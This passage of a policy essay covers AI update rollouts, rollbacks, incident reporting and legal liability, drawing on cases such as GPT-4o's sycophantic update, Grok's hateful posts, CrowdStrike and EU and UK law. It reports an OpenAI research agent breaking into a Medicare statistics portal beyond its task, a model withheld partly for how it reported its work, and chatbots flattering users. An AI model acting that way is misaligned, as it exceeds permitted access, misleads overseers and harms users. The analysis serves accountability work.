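| Promise | What outsiders can see |
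|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports sycophancy scores, which were better for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of how it reported its work to users |
| Announce subtle updates | The release notes give a date for changes such as the GPT-5.5 Instant update of May 2026 |
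| Offer a choice of personalities | ChatGPT has had one since August 2025 |
| Take testers' impressions more seriously | Nothing, unless OpenAI publishes the objections its testers raise |

OpenAI therefore seems to have at least partly kept several of the promises. The evidence is strongest for major launches. The April failure, however, was a routine update to an existing model, and outsiders still depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce about such updates. A good score at launch may also not last, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they retested GPT-5's chat version after two months.

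### Grok and faults outside the model

OpenAI used the system prompt to limit the damage from a bad model, whereas xAI attributed the damage in its case to instructions and code outside the model. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the required review. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

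On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time, xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post, and said the underlying language model was not involved. Outdated instructions in that code had encouraged Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people, so it echoed extremist posts. The code was live for 16 hours before xAI removed it.

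Restoring an older Grok model would have fixed neither fault. In May, the missing safeguard was control over who could edit the prompt. In July, a regression test with a few hundred hateful posts would probably have revealed the problem if xAI had run it on the complete system. The July incident also shows the limits of the promises made in May. A monitoring team is of little use if it takes hours to switch off a chatbot that is praising Hitler, and publishing the prompts had limited value because other code could still add instructions to them.

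Both explanations come from xAI and outsiders can't verify them, but they still give a provider a good reason to put prompt edits through the same procedure as a new model. For an emergency edit like OpenAI's on that Sunday night, the provider can release the change once two people approve it and run the full tests the next morning.

### CrowdStrike and an update for everyone at once

CrowdStrike's faulty file of 19 July 2024 shows what can happen when a company skips the small-percentage stage. The company's root cause analysis found that the file made its Falcon sensor read a 21st input value when the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor therefore read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier files of the same type had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor had never read that value.

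CrowdStrike had tested this type of file in March and had released several others without trouble. It relied on that record and on its faulty validator. If engineers had loaded the actual file on one ordinary Windows computer running the current sensor, the computer would have crashed. A canary release to 1% of the 8.5 million affected devices would have crashed only about 85,000, and the fault was so obvious that engineers would have stopped the rollout within minutes.

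Crashed computers often could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. A rollback method must therefore not depend on anything the update can break. For example, an AI company that lets an agent manage its servers should be able to replace the agent without the agent's help.

### When a quick remedy is not a proven one

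The software update for Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall reached most of the cars quickly. According to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) from NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, 1,821,966 cars, about 90% of the total, had the update by the first report in May 2024, and almost 99% had it by January 2026. These figures don't measure whether the update made drivers safer.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall update had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, and its summary table records no injuries or deaths from them. NHTSA's earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot was adequate to fix safety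 threat* reported that the earlier investigation covered roughly 1,000 crashes over two years.

These counts can't show whether Autopilot became safer, because the 20 crashes cover only about four months and three categories of crash, and NHTSA gives no figure for the distance driven with Autopilot before or after the update. NHTSA had other reasons for concern. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in tests with the camera obscured, the regulator could not find a difference in when the car began to warn an inattentive driver. Tesla had also released further updates for related problems outside the recall, which makes it harder to tell what the recall achieved.

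It is unclear whether NHTSA has finished this inquiry. The agency closed two other Tesla investigations in 2026, but neither concerned the Autopilot recall. One involved a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Tesla had updated the software, and the incidents were mostly minor, but NHTSA said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect (CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*).

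The other case suggests that a software remedy can work. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the closure to a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had issued an update in early 2022. Reports of unexpected braking fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese-language TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). A fall this large over several years is much better evidence that the remedy worked than an installation count would be, although owners may also have tired of complaining.

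Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem with school buses. Some stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The company updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Installation was not the problem, because Waymo owns all its cars and its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), confirms that every affected car had the new software.

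On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo declared the update complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

How long a provider should wait before calling a fault repaired depends on how often the fault occurred before the update. By the rule of three, a useful minimum is the time in which the old version would have produced three incidents. That is three days for a fault that appeared 30 times a month. For one that appeared three times a month, it is a month, and a first week without incidents would be weak evidence of a repair. The period should also include the conditions in which the fault arose. If a self-driving car mishandled school buses, for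 example, the period should include school days.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A person who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice may still be ill after the provider has restored the old version. The provider could use software to search conversations from the faulty period for mentions of stopping a medicine and send those users a correction in the app. Because these conversations are very private, the provider should limit the search to serious harms and keep staff from reading more than they need to.

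Carmakers have to contact owners even when the remedy installs automatically. Tesla, for example, began notifying owners in February 2024. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o fault on its blog, which users who believed the chatbot's praise had no particular reason to read. Georgetown Law asked how the company had told users that ChatGPT had been validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

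Agents leave more to undo after a rollback because they take actions. A provider can refund a purchase and restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that an employer has read. During the first stage of a rollout, the provider could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or ask for approval before any action that is hard to reverse. If engineers switch versions halfway through a task, the restored model may continue a plan that the faulty one made, so it is safer to pause the task and ask the user.

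Faults can also persist in stored memories after a rollback. One user reported that after an hour GPT-4o began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. If the software had saved "the user has a divine mission" as a memory, the restored model would have read that note at the start of later conversations. The same problem occurs when a user continues an old chat, because the restored model reads the faulty version's replies. A provider can deal with the saved memories by labeling each one with the version that wrote it and hiding those from the faulty period until the user has reviewed them.

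The fault may also return through the provider's own data. Alenezi warns that systems can amplify their own biases when they influence the data they are later trained on. Training a later model on the ratings users gave to flattering answers in late April would teach it to flatter again, so the provider should leave those ratings out. If a company has published faulty weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using them.

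### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can also become attached to a version that the provider wants to withdraw. The sycophantic update lasted only a few days, too short for many people to build habits around it. GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched.

Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o and complained that their prompts no longer gave the same results. Others described the model as a friend or companion and said they were grieving. Within about a day, Sam Altman said paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again. The company also made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

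On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The model remained available through the API at the time, but this was of little use to people who only knew the app. Lawsuits over harm linked to GPT-4o were already pending.

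The protests did not prove that GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted to keep it. A model that agrees with everything may attract the users most at risk of depending on it, and giving in to them could prolong the harm. But taking it away overnight can hurt them too, especially if they have few people to talk to.

Two weeks' notice was better than the lack of notice in August, but still short for someone who had talked to the same model every evening for a year. A provider could first stop new users from choosing the old model, then give existing users perhaps three months to move, along with a way to save their conversations and a clear explanation of what will change. If the old model is actively dangerous, the provider should restrict the dangerous behaviour at once with filters or a new prompt, and tell users that the model has changed.

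## Assigning responsibility for how the system behaves

OpenAI has explained how its sycophantic GPT-4o update went wrong, but not who approved it. In a large company, even people who want to answer that question can find it hard, because one update may combine the work of several teams.

Assigning responsibility gets harder when several companies are involved. A patient who asks a clinic's chatbot about a blood test may be reading the output of a model that one company trained and another runs on its servers, under instructions that the clinic wrote. The answers can also change without anyone deciding to change them, for example when someone edits a website that the chatbot consults. Each party can then truthfully say that it did nothing unusual, and the patient doesn't know whom to complain to.

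### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

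Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody pressed a wrong button, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after learning from that building. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible. He argues that society must either accept such gaps in responsibility or give up these machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

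The main reply is that people can be responsible for more than a single output. The manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes surprise people, chose to sell it anyway, and decided how closely to monitor it. Matthias partly accepts this, saying in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers. There are also several kinds of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame for one unforeseeable answer, a company can owe the user an explanation and have a duty to prevent the next one.

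The reply is especially good for chatbots that don't learn in use. A provider that hosts its model has far more control than the maker of the lift, because it can test a new version, monitor it and withdraw it. There will still be some harms that no reasonable test would have found. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

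### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Managers had known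 for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

The operators did shut off the pumps, and Elish concedes that their actions contributed to the accident. Her concept would be dangerous if it excused everyone who works with a machine. A better use is to ask what the person knew, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to do anything else. By these standards, a nurse who trusted a screen with no warnings on it usually has an excuse, but an engineer who skips a required test does not.

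AI companies can shift blame for a system's behaviour onto individual employees. When xAI blamed a Grok incident on an unauthorised edit to the prompt, the more useful question was why one person had been able to make that edit.

### What each party can change, see and stop

Responsibility should follow control, and in most AI services several parties share control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies by whether they build a general-purpose model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product or deploy it. Many services also have a separate host. The table is a rough guide, since contracts and technical arrangements vary.

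| Party | What it can change | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The weights, and the snapshot behind its own alias | Its test results, and traffic on its own servers where the contract allows | Any version it hosts itself |
| Host | Numerical precision, default filters, sometimes the version it serves | Errors and traffic, and conversations if the contract allows | Service to one customer or to all of them |
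| Modifier, who fine-tunes someone else's model | The weights of its own copy | How its copy compares with the original | Its own copy, as long as it hosts it |
| Deployer | The system prompt, documents, tools and choice of model | Whole conversations, complaints, and often what happened afterwards | Its own service |
| User | Questions, saved memories and connected accounts | Their own conversations and the effects on their life | Their own use |

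The deployer is often the first to see harm but cannot repair the weights, and the developer, who can, may never hear about it. Greg Sadler, who led an Australian study in which 64 experts assessed the country's AI laws, argues that regulation should match each risk to the person who can best manage it. In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he compares making businesses responsible for faults inside a developer's model to making drivers install their own airbags.

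A business that deploys a model can't retrain it, but should still take responsibility for its own choices. It can pin a version, run its own tests and switch its chatbot off. Some risks may be beyond the control of anyone in the chain. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* describes an Australian report that maps who can apply each control to an AI agent and identifies gaps where no one currently can. A careful deployer would not give an agent tasks that fall into these gaps.

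### When a deployer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, but Article 25 transfers those duties to another company in three situations.

- **It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.** A recruitment agency sells another firm's CV-ranking software under its own brand. The two companies can still divide the duties differently by contract.
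- **It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.** The retailer that added video analysis to its recruitment software would probably be in this position.
- **It changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.** A hospital takes a general-purpose chatbot and has it decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

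Under a large exception, an original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can put that prohibition in its terms of use, so the hospital could become responsible for a system whose developer has no duty under this provision to explain it. The exception is fair to a developer who never wanted its product in an emergency ward. But the hospital should read the terms before starting, because its own duties remain even if the developer refuses to help.

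Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles suggest, which makes these agreements important. Article 25 does not expressly require suppliers to announce later updates, so a buyer should ask for notice of them in the contract.

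None of this covers a chatbot that isn't high-risk, so its deployer has only the protection that it negotiates.

### A company that answers for the driving

The UK has taken a simpler approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally, and must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. A public register names the entity for each authorisation, so an injured cyclist or a police officer can find out who it is.

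The duty lasts as long as the authorisation does, and updates don't interrupt it. The government can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law or no longer meets the safety test. It can also suspend one while it investigates a suspicion of either.

The Act avoids most of the responsibility gap by holding the entity responsible whether or not it could have predicted what the car would do. A vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence with a human in control, and the regulator doesn't have to prove a state of mind. The regulator can order the entity to prevent similar infractions, pay a penalty, or put things right for road users who suffered loss or even "annoyance". It can't make these orders against the entity if a separately licensed operator, responsible for vehicles that travel without a driver, wholly caused the infraction by breaching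 its duties.

The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from becoming a moral crumple zone. While the car drives itself, they commit no offence through the way it drives. The car may signal them to take over, but it must give them enough time to prepare and keep driving safely in the meantime. Their immunity lasts until that time runs out, though it does not apply in cases such as unpaid tolls or deliberate tampering.

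Regulators depend heavily on what the company tells them, so the Act can require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for that information. If the company gives false or misleading safety information, the nominated individual also commits an offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

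Nobody yet knows how well this works, because the scheme still depends on further regulations. According to Carrilho's summary of the Act for the website Net Zero Compare, the government's target for full implementation is 2027.

### Whether the same model suits a chatbot

Much of this would transfer easily to chatbots. A public register could name one company for each consumer chatbot, and that company would have a continuing duty covering the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. For ChatGPT, that company would be OpenAI. For a clinic's chatbot, it could be the clinic, and the model's developer would have separate duties, much as the Act separates the entity's duties from the operator's.

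The safety standard is the hardest part to adapt to general-purpose chatbots. The Act aims for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and traffic law already lists what drivers must not do. Chatbots have no equivalent list. A regulator could impose a penalty when a chatbot breaks a specific rule, such as a ban on making payments without approval, but it would struggle to define when comforting a user becomes flattery.

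Users also have much more influence over a chatbot than a passenger has over a self-driving car, so someone who spends an hour persuading a chatbot to write a computer virus shouldn't get a driver's immunity. But a user who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice is much closer to the person in the driving seat, because they could not easily see the mistake.

The Act offers a way to reduce the problem. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, so a car may be authorised for motorways but not for city streets. A regulator could similarly authorise a chatbot for a defined task, such as renewing prescriptions, and test it against the standard of a careful pharmacist. For everything else a general-purpose chatbot does, it would be better to adopt the register, the continuing duty and the rules on honest information without the authorisation.

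The rule about taking over would be useful wherever a person has to approve an AI agent's actions. If an employee has four seconds to approve each of 500 payments, the company has created a moral crumple zone, where the employee takes the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent. The company should have to show that the employee had enough time and information to refuse.

### Who decides inside the company

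A company that is responsible for a system still has to decide which of its people can stop a release. Four arrangements are common, and each has a different weakness.

| Who | What they do well | How they fail | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named release owner | Decides quickly, and everyone knows whom to ask | Takes the blame without having had the power to refuse | Written authority to stop a release, and pay that doesn't depend on the launch date |
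| Safety committee | Brings together people with different knowledge | Each member relies on the others, and nobody feels responsible for the result | Recorded individual votes, and a chair who signs |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely, and sees only what managers show it | A direct line from the head of safety, and a report on every override |
| Outside auditor | Has no product to launch | Depends on the client for fees and access, and checks a version that soon changes | Someone other than the managers appoints the auditor, who can inspect records without warning |

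These ways of assigning responsibility work better in combination. A release owner is enough for a routine prompt edit. For a new model, the owner would need the committee's approval, and the board would hear whenever the chief executive overruled them. An auditor can't review every update, but can pick 20 at random and check whether the company followed its own rules. If the company has broken its rules in 10% of its updates, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of those updates.

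The release owner's position is the easiest to abuse. The British Act protects its nominated individual by requiring their consent to the role and giving them a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. A release owner should similarly be able to decline the role and record objections, and should not take the blame for a fault that other people hid.

Lawmakers have mostly concentrated on auditors. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by them. It would not itself require any audits. Under the 2025 draft of another California bill, SB 813, developers could voluntarily apply for certification from private organisations designated by the state. Certification would give them a defence in some lawsuits. Both bills may have changed since these drafts,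 so companies would need to check their current status before relying on them.

AB 1405 deals with auditors who behave badly, while SB 813 gives companies a reason to seek an outside check. Under SB 813, private certifiers may compete for clients by being lenient, so the state would have to be willing to remove a certifier whose approved models kept causing harm.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible promises, but the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. If a company postpones its audit or ignores the result, outsiders can criticise it but can't use the accord to make it comply.

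### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Even a company with clear decision rights can fail to notify the people its system has harmed. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

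Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs | Up to 54 |
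| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline | 5 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about it | 4 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* dates the break-in to 18 June, which accounts for the extra day in its title. Most of the delay came from OpenAI failing to notice what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. No reporting deadline would have shortened that delay unless it had started from the break-in.

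The 29 days between finding the breach and reporting it are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia had the server and its own testers, and needed five days to confirm the weakness once OpenAI wrote. It could have started in August if OpenAI had written then, but a known weakness stayed open in a government system during the delay.

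OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed a public inbox for security tips that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, so the government contributed to the delay, though by days rather than weeks. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had even met Altman in September, a week before the government received formal notice.

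On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six incidents. The Medicare breach was not among them. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track". Delaying a public announcement is reasonable while a hole is still open, because other attackers could use it. That risk is also why the developer should tell the system's owner immediately, since only the owner can close the hole.

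Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The government's rapid review found that the agent had broken no current law. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies will have to report such incidents immediately and open their models to evaluation. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports only a promise to consider these duties. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and had not yet announced a reporting deadline. It is also considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

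Companies that report promptly may get some protection from penalties, which is a good idea because a company that expects punishment for every report has a reason not to look for incidents. The protection should cover the report but not the carelessness that caused the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends.

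A company doesn't have to wait for the law. It could adopt deadlines like these:

1. **The owner of the affected system, within 24 hours of a credible sign.** A person telephones, and keeps trying until somebody at the other end confirms that they understand.
2. **The national authority, within 72 hours.** The report separates what the company knows from what it suspects.
3. **Affected users, as soon as there is something they can do,** such as changing a password or ignoring certain advice.
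4. **The public, once the hole is closed, or on a fixed date if the owner is slow to close it.**

The objection to a 24-hour deadline is that a company reviewing billions of agent runs will find many false alarms and may overwhelm small agencies with them. The word "credible" therefore needs a definition, such as requiring a log that shows the agent reading a non-public file. The Medicare incident would have met that definition long before OpenAI finished its investigation.

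### A clinic whose model changes overnight

Suppose an Australian clinic has a chatbot on its website that answers questions about appointments and test preparation. If a patient mentions a warning sign such as chest pain, the chatbot tells them to call an ambulance and sends an alert to a nurse. The clinic wrote the prompt and built the alert, but the model runs on a host's servers, and the clinic reaches it through an alias.

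At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, the host points the alias to a newer snapshot. The new model is better on average, but it sometimes words the alert differently, and the clinic's software ignores alerts it doesn't recognise. The model also words its advice more gently, and tells some patients to rest and see how they feel. The share of urgent conversations in which the nurse isn't alerted rises from 0.5% to 12%. With 25 urgent conversations a day, missed alerts increase from one every eight days to three a day.

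The developer tested its model thoroughly but could not have known about this clinic's alert format. The host had documented that the alias may change. The clinic changed nothing. The nurse on duty saw no alerts and assumed that the morning was quiet. If a patient is harmed, an investigator may start by asking the nurse why she didn't check the conversations. That would make her the crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision that other people had made.

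The clinic made the most important mistake, because it used an alias for a task where a missed alert could kill someone. It could have pinned a snapshot and tested the next one before switching. A daily test would have been a useful second defence. If software had run 50 saved urgent conversations every morning and raised an alarm when two or more failed to produce an alert, it would have had a nearly 99% chance of catching the new version on the first morning. The old version would have caused a false alarm about once in 38 days.

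The clinic will probably also carry most of the legal responsibility. Usback (2025), in *When Machines Malpractice*, expects Australian healthcare providers that use AI to generally remain the main accountable parties, and thinks courts are unlikely to accept reliance on an AI recommendation as a sufficient defence. This is fair where the clinic could have prevented the harm, but it gives the host little reason to announce its changes. The clinic has to get the host to commit to this in the contract, and a small clinic may have to join with others or buy through a larger vendor to have enough bargaining power.

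A fair division might look like this. One person or company is responsible for each task, and the last column lists the help they need from others.

| Task | Who is responsible | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | The clinic's medical director approves each model version before patients use it | The host offers a pinned version and keeps the old one available for at least 90 days |
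| **Testing** | The clinic tests the alert and its medical advice; the developer tests the model in general | The developer names the exact snapshot it tested and lists known faults |
| **Monitoring** | The clinic's practice manager runs the daily test and reads a sample of conversations | The host reports errors and outages |
| **Notice** | The host tells the clinic 30 days before re-pointing an alias, or at once for an urgent security repair; the clinic tells affected patients | The developer tells the host what has changed |
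| **Stopping** | Any nurse or receptionist can switch the chatbot off and show a telephone number instead | The host restores the earlier snapshot on request |
| **Redress** | The clinic contacts patients whose alerts failed, arranges care and handles complaints | The host and developer preserve their logs and share the cost if their own failures contributed |

On the Tuesday in the example, the daily test fails at six and the practice manager gets a message on her phone. She switches the chatbot off. A nurse then reads every conversation since two o'clock and calls the one patient who mentioned chest pain during the night.

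## Who is liable when an updated system causes harm

If the patient with chest pain had rested at home, as the chatbot advised, and suffered lasting heart damage, a court would have to decide who pays. Most such claims rest on negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays if it harmed someone by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it was careful, but the injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

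### Judging a product as of its sale

A chatbot's faults are mostly design defects, because its users share the same weights and instructions. A design defect affects every unit of a product, such as a kettle model whose switch overheats, while a manufacturing defect affects a particular unit, such as one kettle that leaves the factory with a loose wire.

The American Law Institute summarised US law in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many courts follow. Under the Restatement, a product must have been defective when it was sold or distributed. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. California's courts also treat a design as defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In Europe, a 1985 directive excused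 a producer if the defect probably didn't exist when the producer put the product into circulation.

This rule is fair to a kettle maker, which can't stop the owner from dropping the kettle or repairing it badly, but it suits a chatbot poorly. Someone who opened an account in 2024 may be using a system in 2027 that has none of its original parts, so their sign-up date is little help in identifying what harmed them. A court can address this by treating each update as a new distribution. That works when the update introduced the fault, but less well when the provider did nothing. For example, a filter may have been good when the provider released it and useless a year later because attackers had learned to evade it.

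Updates also help claimants show that a safer design was available. In a case about a kettle, the claimant usually needs an expert to describe a safer design that the maker could have used. After a bad chatbot update, the claimant can point to the previous version. The provider may answer that the previous version was worse in other ways, such as refusing too many reasonable medical questions.

### What the EU's new directive covers

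The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left a one-day gap because the 1985 directive continues to cover only products from before that date. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, but several law firms' summaries still give the old date.

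The European Union's directive treats software as a product, whether or not users pay for it. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, this includes software used through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

However, information is not a product, and a chatbot mostly produces information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held, under the 1985 directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot provider may argue that the same reasoning applies to its answers. The argument is weaker for a chatbot than for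 a newspaper, since it would be odd for the law to cover AI systems expressly and then exclude most of what they do, but courts have not yet settled the question.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. If a flattering chatbot persuades someone to put their savings into a hopeless business, they cannot use it to recover the lost money and would have to rely on other national law.

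### Manufacturer's control

A manufacturer has control over a product if it supplies or authorises updates, components or modifications, or if it can supply updates. The provider of a hosted chatbot therefore keeps control as long as it runs the service. It is also responsible for another company's tool if it presents the tool as part of its product, but not just because its software can technically connect to the tool.

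Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may rightly expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning and when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control, when that control ended. A hosted chatbot is still under its provider's control when it injures someone, so a court would presumably judge the version the person was using at the time.

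According to the recitals, warnings don't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A provider could not avoid liability just by telling users that the chatbot makes mistakes. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

### The later-defect and development-risk defences

Article 11 contains two easily confused defences. The later-defect defence depends on when the defect arose, while the development-risk defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered it.

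| | Later-defect defence, Article 11(1)(c) | Development-risk defence, Article 11(1)(e) |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must prove | The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market | The most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect |
| Software within the manufacturer's control | The manufacturer loses this defence | The defence remains, but covers what people could have discovered while the manufacturer kept control |
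| National differences | None | A country may keep existing rules that exclude it, or add exclusions for specific kinds of product |

Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose after the product was placed on the market, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Manufacturers lose that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within their control.

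If an update in June makes a chatbot dangerously flattering, the provider can't defend itself by proving that the chatbot was fine in March. It could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault. That would be hard to prove for sycophancy, because anyone can download tests for it. The defence is more plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher has described, but the provider has to keep up with the research for as long as it controls the product.

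The directive doesn't require manufacturers to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if it offered the update and the owner didn't install it. The provider of a hosted chatbot can rarely use this defense, because it installs the updates itself.

### When an update creates a new product

Article 4 defines a substantial modification first by the product safety rules that apply to the product, such as the AI Act's definition for high-risk systems. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk. Adding a payment tool to a chatbot would probably qualify if the first assessment had covered only conversation.

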